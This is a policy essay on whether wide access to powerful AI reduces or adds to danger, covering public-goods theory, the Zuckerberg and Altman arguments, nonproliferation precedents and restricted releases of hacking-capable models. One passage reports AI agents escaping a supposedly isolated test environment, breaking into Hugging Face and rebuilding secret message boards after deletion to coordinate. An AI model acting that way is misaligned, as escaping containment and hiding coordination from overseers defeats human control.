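Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort AI safety work using the same three rules. Their example of the sum rule is building shared standards for testing AI, which need wide participation so that developers can't move to countries with laxer rules. They compare this with controls on the gases that damage the ozone layer. Their best-shot examples are research breakthroughs, such as better ways to prove mathematically that a program does what its designers intend. Their weakest-link examples are basic safety capacity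 and monitoring in every country where people develop or deploy AI.

That last category is too broad. A hospital in Malawi that uses a chatbot carelessly harms its own patients, while a laboratory that loses control of a dangerous system may harm people everywhere. Only the laboratory resembles the low stretch of sea wall, so each safety task should be considered separately.

Finding a software flaw and writing the patch is a best-shot task, because one good team can do it for everyone. Installing the patch mostly protects whoever installs it. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disabled computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used two months earlier, and computers with the patch were safe from that attack even if the computers around them didn't have it.

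Within a single network, though, patching can be a weakest-link good. A month later, a program called NotPetya got into the Danish shipping company Maersk through accounting software in Ukraine. It stole passwords from the first machines it infected and used them to take over others, including patched ones, and it soon crippled Maersk's computers worldwide. Keeping NotPetya out therefore depended on Maersk's weakest office. The company was able to rebuild its network from just one copy of essential data, which had survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the machine offline.

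A company or government can move such a boundary by cutting connections or checking passwords more strictly, which is much harder with an airborne virus. So a country has good reasons to help its suppliers and neighbours patch their systems, but it can still protect itself a good deal while others are less secure.

Reports of AI failures mostly follow the sum rule. If a hundred countries report them and one doesn't, the hundred still learn nearly as much. Occasionally one report is enough, as when a user finds a dangerous flaw in a model that the whole world uses. A missing report matters more when a failure shows up in only one place. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a less widely spoken language, and speakers of that language are best able to notice. Brookings suggests that African researchers could specialise in this kind of testing. They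 would need some access to the model, but not the ability to build one.

Preventing a dangerous release is the task that comes closest to a true weakest-link good. Suppose three countries each have an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and two of them guard theirs perfectly. If the third publishes its model's weights, people everywhere can copy them and nobody can recall the copies, so the other two countries' safeguards do little to protect anyone.

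But a country can be the weakest link only if someone there could release a dangerous model. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that most of the risks may come from a handful of countries, even though the consequences would reach everyone. Frontier models need enormous computing power, most of which is in the United States and China. Malawi has no frontier model to release, so for now it cannot be the weakest link. It could become the weakest link if models with dangerous abilities became cheap to build, or if a developer looking for lax rules moved there. It would then need laws, inspectors and secure data centres, which wider access to frontier AI would not provide.

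Discovering a reliable way to control very capable AI is a best-shot task, because only one group has to succeed. The theory predicts that everyone will underinvest in it and hope that someone else succeeds. Using the discovery is a weakest-link task among the laboratories that build such systems, since one that ignores it could endanger everyone. The method therefore has to reach every frontier developer, which is much less demanding than reaching every country.

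Sharing a method can also be risky. Blomquist and colleagues point out that research on how models work internally may help people both to supervise AI and to make it more powerful. They think tests for harmful behaviour, incident response procedures and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from advances in capability. Countries could share these tools widely, as they shared the smallpox vaccine. For riskier methods, Blomquist and colleagues suggest selective disclosure or trusted intermediaries.

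They also warn that calling AI safety a global public good can weaken accountability, because the few companies and governments that create most of the danger can more easily avoid responsibility when everyone shares it. Developing countries raised a similar objection in climate negotiations, where they resisted equal obligations for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. The weakest-link rule can help identify where protection is lowest, but it doesn't determine who should pay to raise it.

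Weak protection does not necessarily mean that a country mainly lacks technology. According to Barrett, India had smallpox vaccine but failed to eliminate the disease on its own because it lacked technical and managerial expertise. Brookings describes a similar problem with AI safety in Africa. Anyone can download an open model, but one Nvidia A100, a chip that researchers use to study and modify such models, cost 75% of a year's average income in Kenya. Funders mostly pay for AI in health, farming and schools rather than for safety research, and governments are poorly equipped to enforce safeguards against the most dangerous uses.

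## Does wider access to powerful AI reduce danger or add to it?

A powerful AI model, unlike the smallpox vaccine, can arm people as well as protect them, so whether sharing it makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger. The heads of OpenAI and Meta believe sharing protects people on balance, mainly because they think the worst outcome would be for a few people to hold a decisive technology that everyone else lacks.

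### The argument from balance of power

In a speech in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, available in full on Dailymotion, Sam Altman argued for sharing control of powerful AI. He thought early versions of superintelligence, AI that could eventually run a large company or do research better than any human, might be only a couple of years away. He warned that centralising it in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He admitted that some things will go wrong if control is shared, but he preferred that to having "one thing go mega-wrong", by which he meant permanent totalitarian control.

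Altman expects things to go wrong, so he also wants society to prepare for threats such as freely available biology models that could help people create new pathogens. He called this resilience a core safety strategy, though not the only one. He also wants more work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), urgent regulation and perhaps an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

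Mark Zuckerberg goes further in the essay he published through Meta on 10 August 2026, which makes a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford a better lawyer than the other. Similarly, he argues that if only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, they could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair every system.

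Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. If one party alone has very powerful AI, it can dominate everyone else.
2. If many parties have it, they keep one another in check.
3. Wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers.
4. Society can survive and correct whatever harm still gets through.
5. Limits on access lead to concentration, so there is no stable middle course.

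Therefore, the safest course is to give powerful AI to everyone.

Zuckerberg's argument needs all five premises. Altman does not assume that defence will happen without deliberate effort, so his argument depends mostly on the claim that domination would be worse than the misuse that sharing would allow.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Anyone who wants to take over a country has always needed many helpers, including soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and those helpers can refuse. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose drones, censors and administrators were all AI systems would need far fewer willing people, so the premise about domination is plausible even without superintelligence.

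Poorer countries may face this danger early. Many have weaker courts and newspapers, and nearly all depend on AI that foreign companies control. A foreign company or government could back a local faction in return for minerals or a market. There are precedents. In 1954 the CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, whose land reform had affected the American-owned United Fruit Company by taking some of its land. The company had lobbied Washington to act, though historians disagree about how much that mattered. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

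Giving everyone an AI agent would not necessarily help, because the company that supplies the agents gains power too. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, two researchers in Singapore, make this objection to Zuckerberg in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. If governments and citizens in Southeast Asia reach superintelligence mainly through Meta, they may become more capable while Meta becomes even more powerful. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which Meta cannot read users' data, and he is giving Meta's independent directors a say over the safety of model releases, but neither measure would end the region's dependence on Meta.

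Users would not have equal power either. Zuckerberg plans a free version for everyone and an auction for people who want more computing power. A bank could therefore buy far more computing power for its superintelligent lawyer than a tenant it wanted to evict could buy for theirs.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better answer to this objection. A ministry with its own copy and machines can keep using the model whatever the developer decides, but so can a criminal gang.

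The claim that there is no middle course is the weakest of the five premises. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute points out that the alternative to open distribution is regulation by elected governments, not a government monopoly. Many countries regulate morphine this way. Thousands of doctors can prescribe it, so no single party controls it, but people can't buy it at a supermarket. Such regulation is less reassuring where the government itself is the likely abuser, the case Zuckerberg has in mind when he writes about tyranny.

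### Can rivals check a system that nobody controls?

A balance of power works by giving people reasons to restrain themselves, so it assumes that they control the technology they hold. Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, makes this objection in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He argues that Zuckerberg has redefined AI safety as a question of who has power and neglected whether anyone can control the systems.

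In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities in an environment it believed was isolated. Platformer reports that the agents had used secret message boards to coordinate their escape, and that they set the boards up again after OpenAI deleted them. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, so a rival company could not have deterred it by threatening OpenAI.

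Zuckerberg cites the same incident as evidence for his view, saying that open models helped with the repairs. They may well have, and that is a real benefit of wide access. But it does not show that the world would have been safer if more people had been running the agents that attacked.

He would guard against losing control by having many agents with different owners, and several laboratories whose models have different values, so that they check one another. This could work if the agents fail in different ways, but copies of one model are likely to share its faults, and a few companies would probably supply most of the world's agents.

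Zuckerberg also describes how this balance could fail. An AI system that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. If it ran on 2% of the world's computing power, it would have the equivalent of 200 units, against 98 for everyone else combined. Giving billions of people free agents would not change that ratio. He therefore wants Meta and other companies to build enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. In effect, individuals would depend on a few giant companies to balance one another.

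His essay also argues, more optimistically, that people will not trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise agents, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But people judge a product mainly by how it performs in everyday use, which reveals little about rare failures. Everyday use also reveals little about harm to others, since an agent could serve a fraudster perfectly.

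### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook is an earlier example of a product that gained users faster than its owner could make it safe. In 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries, arguing that everyone deserved tools and information. According to Trajano and Luyt, Facebook amplified harmful content in Myanmar and failed to moderate it, which they link to conditions in which violence could grow. United Nations investigators also documented the platform's role in spreading hate speech there.

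They conclude that rapid expansion with poor moderation lets harm grow, and they do not blame cheap access itself. The case is also evidence against the idea that equal access creates a balance by itself, because Facebook was open both to people who spread the hatred and to people who opposed it.

Facebook's history in Myanmar is an imperfect guide to AI, since a social network broadcasts what people write and a chatbot mostly answers one person at a time. But open-weight AI is harder to correct than Facebook was. Facebook kept control of its service, so it could hire moderators and change what users saw after the harm became clear. A developer that has published a model's weights can improve the next version but cannot fix the copies already in use.

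### Lawyers, hackers and viruses

Zuckerberg's lawyer example works because a court hears both sides and a judge decides between them. Computer networks have no judge, and an attacker needs only one serious flaw while a defender has to close them all. The IMF concludes in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) that attackers currently have the advantage, because they can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Banks share software and suppliers, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. The IMF adds that poorer economies may be disproportionately exposed.

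Criminals in poorer countries already use ordinary AI tools. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) cites INTERPOL figures from 36 African countries. AI played a part in 55% of reported cybercrimes, and reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, and some of the crimes counted as involving AI might have used it only to write a scam message well.

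Zuckerberg has three reasons for expecting defenders to win. Widely used open-source software tends to become more secure because many people look for its flaws. Police forces and armies have more computing power than criminals, so they can get more out of the same model. And superintelligence should eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. If that happens, there will be little left to hack, so giving everyone hacking tools will matter much less.

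All three are better reasons for optimism about the long run than about the next few years. Wroe worries that the world might go through a period of severe attacks before it reaches any balance. Extra computing power at an American agency also does little for a hospital in Malawi that still runs old software.

Zuckerberg accepts part of this. He proposes that AI companies give the US government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can repair critical systems before the public gets access, and he acknowledges that the government may need "some period of advantage". That is a sensible precaution. But it means he also thinks some defenders should get access first, though he wants the head start to be short and to go to his own government.

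He treats biology differently from computer security. He writes that few precedents show how likely an attack is, so people should approach the risk with humility. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He wants AI labs to keep reducing the biological risks of their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases started to appear.

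Wroe writes that Zuckerberg "exempted" biology from his balance of power. That is a little too strong, since Zuckerberg still wants people to have powerful scientific tools. But for biology he relies on safer models and controls on materials, which are not ways of balancing power. He relies on them because the lawyer example has no biological equivalent. Someone whose neighbour releases a virus gets little protection from owning an equally good AI biologist. Even COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed quickly, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first approvals in Europe and America, and most of the world waited longer for doses.

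Newton's objection is strongest for harms that people cannot correct by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg doesn't explain how his approach would deal with them. If the first case kills millions of people, it is too late to adjust the strategy.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 Nick Bostrom published a general argument about such technologies, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it could not put one back, because it cannot uninvent a technology.

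To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagined that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from ordinary household materials. Real nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce, but this is a matter of luck. If bombs had been easy to make, cities could hardly have survived, however peaceful most people were. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, that would be 830 people in a world of 8.3 billion.

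Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would choose destruction.

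If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true of some future AI, society could not survive its mistakes with that AI and correct them. Giving it to everyone would be disastrous even if almost everyone used it well. Bostrom did not claim to have proved the hypothesis, though, and the fact that no technology has destroyed civilization so far is weak evidence about future ones.

Bostrom's possible remedies include very effective policing and much stronger global government. At the extreme, he imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could stop an attack before it happened. He acknowledged that such surveillance could support a tyranny, the outcome Altman and Zuckerberg fear. He also described technologies that would tempt a few powerful states to strike first, so a black ball may be dangerous even if only governments have it.

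### How risk grows with the number of holders

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of people with a dangerous technology matters. Suppose that n parties hold it and that each has the same yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. Each avoids one with probability 1 − p, so they all avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is therefore

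1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses p = 0.1%, or one in a thousand, as an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure for any AI system.

| Holders | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years | p that would keep the yearly risk at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 18% | 86% | 0.0025% |

With 200 holders of powerful AI instead of five, each would have to be 40 times as safe to keep the total risk the same. That standard would be hard to meet if only the first five are laboratories with large security teams.

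Zuckerberg could reply that wide access changes p itself. Let p = a × s, where a is the chance that a holder tries to cause a catastrophe or starts one by accident, and s is the chance that the world's defences fail to stop it. If defences fail half the time with five holders, they must fail only 1.25% of the time with 200 holders to cancel out the extra risk. Wide access to AI might improve defence that much against ordinary hacking, but this is much harder to believe for a new virus.

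The total risk also depends on whether the holders' failures are independent. If all 200 holders run the same model and it fails either for everyone or for no one, the yearly risk is just 0.1%. Rivalry could raise the risk by making each holder hurry. Deterrence can lower p, as it may have done among nuclear-armed states, but it works poorly against attackers whom nobody can identify.

The most important omission is the danger Altman and Zuckerberg emphasise, that one of only five holders might use the technology to seize power. Suppose that this is as bad as any other catastrophe and that having 200 holders would rule it out. With p at 0.1%, five holders are still safer unless the yearly chance of such a takeover exceeds about 18%. If p is a hundred times smaller, the threshold falls to about 0.2%, and spreading the technology looks much more attractive.

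The answer can therefore differ between models. A chatbot that helps with homework and tax forms has a p close to zero, so there is little safety reason to restrict it and some reason not to. For a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, p might be large enough to outweigh a serious risk of domination.

### How long can a few people keep a capability to themselves?

Restricting access helps only if the restrictions hold, and open-weight models make that difficult. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier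 cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

The gap is longer for some skills than for others. British and American government testers found that a newer Chinese open model, Kimi K3, was well behind the leading American models at attacking computer systems, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It was still the best open-weight model at these tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Companies outside China also release open models. Meta opened the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026, Axios reports.

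Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why such gaps close. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years. Governments can watch a few enormous data centres, but they would eventually have to watch ordinary computers to stop everyone from ever running a model that can help make smallpox. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls avoided this problem because they could concentrate on enriched uranium.

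Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed preventing the spread of AI that could cause mass harm by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She agrees the threat is real but thinks an indefinite ban on access would be oppressive and ineffective. She would instead use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During that time, governments and companies could warn the operators of power grids, build better defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. She also supports delaying open releases to lengthen the buffer.

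This approach appeared earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present as a narrow window for such work and insists that preparation must reinforce AI regulation, not replace it. Bengio and colleagues find that measures to build resilience are so far uneven and largely untested.

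Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, and she doesn't think adaptation would do much against AI systems that escape human control. Four to seven months is not long, given that many British hospitals had still not installed the WannaCry patch two months after its release.

Restricting access to a model can also delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model or find a foreign substitute, from ordinary defenders and from opportunists, who would use a dangerous model only if it were easy to get. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average to obtain an equivalent of a restricted model, and defenders need 1.43 years. The waiting times are exponentially distributed, so each group's chance of success stays the same from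 month to month until it succeeds.

After a year of restriction, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have an equivalent model. Immediate release would have given everyone the model, so access at that point would be 39 percentage points higher among these attackers and 50 points higher among defenders. The larger gain for defenders supports Zuckerberg's position. But access would also be nearly 100 points higher among opportunists, who have almost no other way of getting the model. Commey does not conclude that release is better. His rates are assumptions, and each of the four release policies he compares is best under some of those assumptions.

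One of those policies gives selected defenders the model first and releases it later. This creates a real head start only if the defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers find an equivalent and before the public release. Under Commey's assumptions, the chance of that is

m / (m + k) × (1 − e^(−(m + k)T))

where

- m is 1 divided by the average time, in years, that defenders need,
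- k is 1 divided by the average time that sophisticated attackers need to find an equivalent,
- T is the time until public release.

Suppose for illustration that defenders need six months on average, attackers need 1.05 years and public release comes after one year. Defenders' chance of success is about 64%. Doubling the head start to two years raises it only to 68%, because attackers may find an equivalent in the meantime. Halving the time defenders need, to three months, raises it to 80%. A developer that holds a model back should therefore worry at least as much about how fast defenders can use it to make repairs as about how long the model stays secret.

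### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders who went first

Anthropic tried this policy in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* promises up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

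Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making Mythos sound impressive, but it also cites outside testers. One of them, the AI Security Institute, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

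Repairs were much slower than discoveries. Anthropic also scanned more than a thousand open-source projects, and by 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Part of the backlog reflects how recent the reports were, since the industry normally allows 90 days before making a flaw public. But the numbers fit the IMF's view that patching is the slow part. Companies that could repair their own code did better, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model that was already on sale. That is some evidence for Zuckerberg's claim that wide access helps defenders.

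Whoever decides who gets access first has a good deal of power. TNW's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* reports that euro-area finance ministers demanded access after learning that no European Union institution had it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of the countries, including India but none in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic said it planned to extend access much further, because hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best tools. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

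On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it lacked safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had them. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The episode clearly showed anyone outside the United States the dependence that Trajano and Luyt describe.

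The government later lifted the restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company now sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit help in dangerous areas, while vetted security teams and biologists can apply for Mythos 5.2. The argument from balance of power rules out this kind of compromise, though the compromise lasts only as long as no one publishes an equally capable model without safeguards.

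People without access to Mythos still benefit from some of the repairs. A clinic in Malawi that updates Firefox gets Mozilla's 271 fixes without using the model that helped find the flaws. But if a small local firm wrote the clinic's patient records program, a Glasswing partner has probably never examined it, and the firm would need access to a capable model to find the program's flaws before an attacker does.

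## Can access be exchanged for restraint?

A country that controls a valuable technology can offer it to others on condition that they accept limits. Nuclear power spread partly through such bargains, with mixed results. The chemicals that replaced ozone-destroying gases also spread partly this way, with much better results. People who want a similar bargain for AI usually start from the nuclear case.

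### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear bombs. That December, President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations in *Atoms for Peace* (1953) that the knowledge of how to build them would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and similar materials to a new international agency, which would use them for medicine, farming and electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world".

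Eisenhower's plan mostly restrained the countries that gave away nuclear material, since they could no longer use that material in bombs. He saw it as an advantage that the plan could begin without worldwide inspections, which the rival powers had failed to agree on.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never became the bank of nuclear material he had described. Instead, the United States made its own agreements with about forty countries and supplied research reactors, fuel and training. In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had correctly warned his American counterpart that reactors would also give other countries material for bombs. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and a country that can separate the plutonium from the used fuel can make a weapon.

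In the 1950s Canada helped India build a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier secured the right to inspect the reactor. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

India had refused to join a more careful bargain, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. There are five: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The main terms are:

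- **No new weapons (Articles I and II).** The five promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other countries make them. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive, which rules out "peaceful" explosions like India's.
- **Inspections (Article III).** Members without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check all their peaceful nuclear material. The five accept no such duty.
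- **Peaceful technology (Article IV).** All members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it promise to do so.
- **Disarmament (Article VI).** All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.
- **Withdrawal (Article X).** A member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

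Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons is easier to enforce than the promise to pursue disarmament. Inspectors can count a country's uranium, but Article VI, the disarmament clause, contains no number or deadline that anyone could check. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states still have warheads, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

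Countries that stayed out of the NPT also lost less access to nuclear trade than one might expect. A supplier could still sell to a non-member if inspectors could check the material sold, even if the buyer had a secret plant elsewhere. The main suppliers did not agree until 1992 to insist on inspections of all a buyer's nuclear facilities.

Still, in 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that people generally credit the NPT with keeping the number down, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for uninterested countries being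 more likely to join. But the offer of peaceful technology may have contributed little to this, since many members also had American protection or feared American sanctions.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

In an earlier study, *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined the effects of giving countries access to nuclear technology. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He tested whether countries that had received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, allowing for other influences such as wealth and military disputes. He concluded that they were, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying power reactors raised the risk. This is probably because engineers and equipment from a civilian programme make a weapons programme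 cheaper and more likely to work.

Several scholars disputed this in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had found in his own research that the dangerous help was narrower, such as bomb designs or plants for making weapons-grade material. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help first.

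Nicholas Miller makes a different objection in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a country more able to build a bomb. But he argues that it also makes other governments more likely to discover secret weapons work, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel.

The disagreement is partly about which number matters. Suppose civilian help doubles a country's chance of starting a weapons programme from 0.2% to 0.4% a year. Over fifty years, its risk would rise from about 10% to 18%. That is a large increase, but more than four in five recipients would still not start a programme in that time, so Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. The statistics are also fragile, because only about thirty countries have explored building nuclear weapons and only ten have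 built them.

Suppliers also did not consistently use civilian nuclear help to reward restraint. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that they mainly helped allies, democracies and their enemies' enemies, and that concern about proliferation explained very little about whom they helped.

A stricter exchange has worked better. Under a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up making nuclear fuel, which can bring a country close to having a bomb. Cleary reports in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* that Taiwan later accepted the same condition, which American officials called the "Gold Standard". The Emirates now get about a quarter of their electricity from four reactors that a South Korean company built.

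The nearest equivalent for AI would be to let a country use a model over the internet without giving it the weights. Unlike electricity, though, an AI model's answers might help someone design a weapon, so the developer would have to control what the model does for its users as well as keep the weights secure.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Rich countries had produced most of them, but China and India were about to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people. If those refrigerators had used CFCs, they could have undone much of the benefit of cuts elsewhere.

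The protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person an extra ten years to comply. After several amendments, rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with exceptions for a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

Rich countries also agreed in 1990 to pay the additional cost of switching through a Multilateral Fund. If converting a factory costs $3 million and the new process saves $1 million, the fund pays about $2 million. Rich and developing countries each have seven seats on the fund's governing committee, and a decision needs a majority of both groups. After the agreement on the fund, China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed out.

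Every country has now joined the protocol, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the protocol will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2100. The Multilateral Fund has cost donors a few billion dollars over more than three decades.

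Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising since about 2012. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect the cheating without entering a factory because the gas was in the air, whereas a secretly trained AI model leaves no such trace.

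The Montreal Protocol worked better than the nuclear bargain mainly because the technology that rich countries shared was itself the safe substitute. Each factory that switched made fewer dangerous chemicals, so donors could help as many factories as they could afford without arming anyone. Every reactor a nuclear supplier provides generates electricity but also brings its owner a little closer to a bomb. It also helped the protocol that a fairly small number of companies made CFCs, that some of them could profit from selling the replacements, and that rich countries made the largest cuts first. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

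AI's closest equivalent to a safe substitute is probably a narrow tool, such as a program that reads X-rays, or a general model that cannot help with biological weapons. A fund could pay to distribute these. But new refrigerants replaced CFCs in the same factories, whereas giving a clinic in Malawi a safe model would not stop a laboratory in California from building a dangerous one. An AI agreement that closely resembled the Montreal Protocol would require the leading developers to stop building the dangerous kind of system first.

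### Three pillars for AI

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025), from the University of Oxford, combines elements of both precedents. It defines AI benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes many mechanisms that could support the framework's three pillars.

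**Redistribution.** An AI company could sign a windfall clause, a promise to donate part of its profits if they become enormous. Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid. Or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends around the world. The fund would grow as the companies did, which may be when displaced workers most need help. Money is the safest benefit to share, though a government could spend it on AI chips.

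The difficulty is getting anyone to pay. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns so that any excess would go to its non-profit parent, but removed the cap in 2025.

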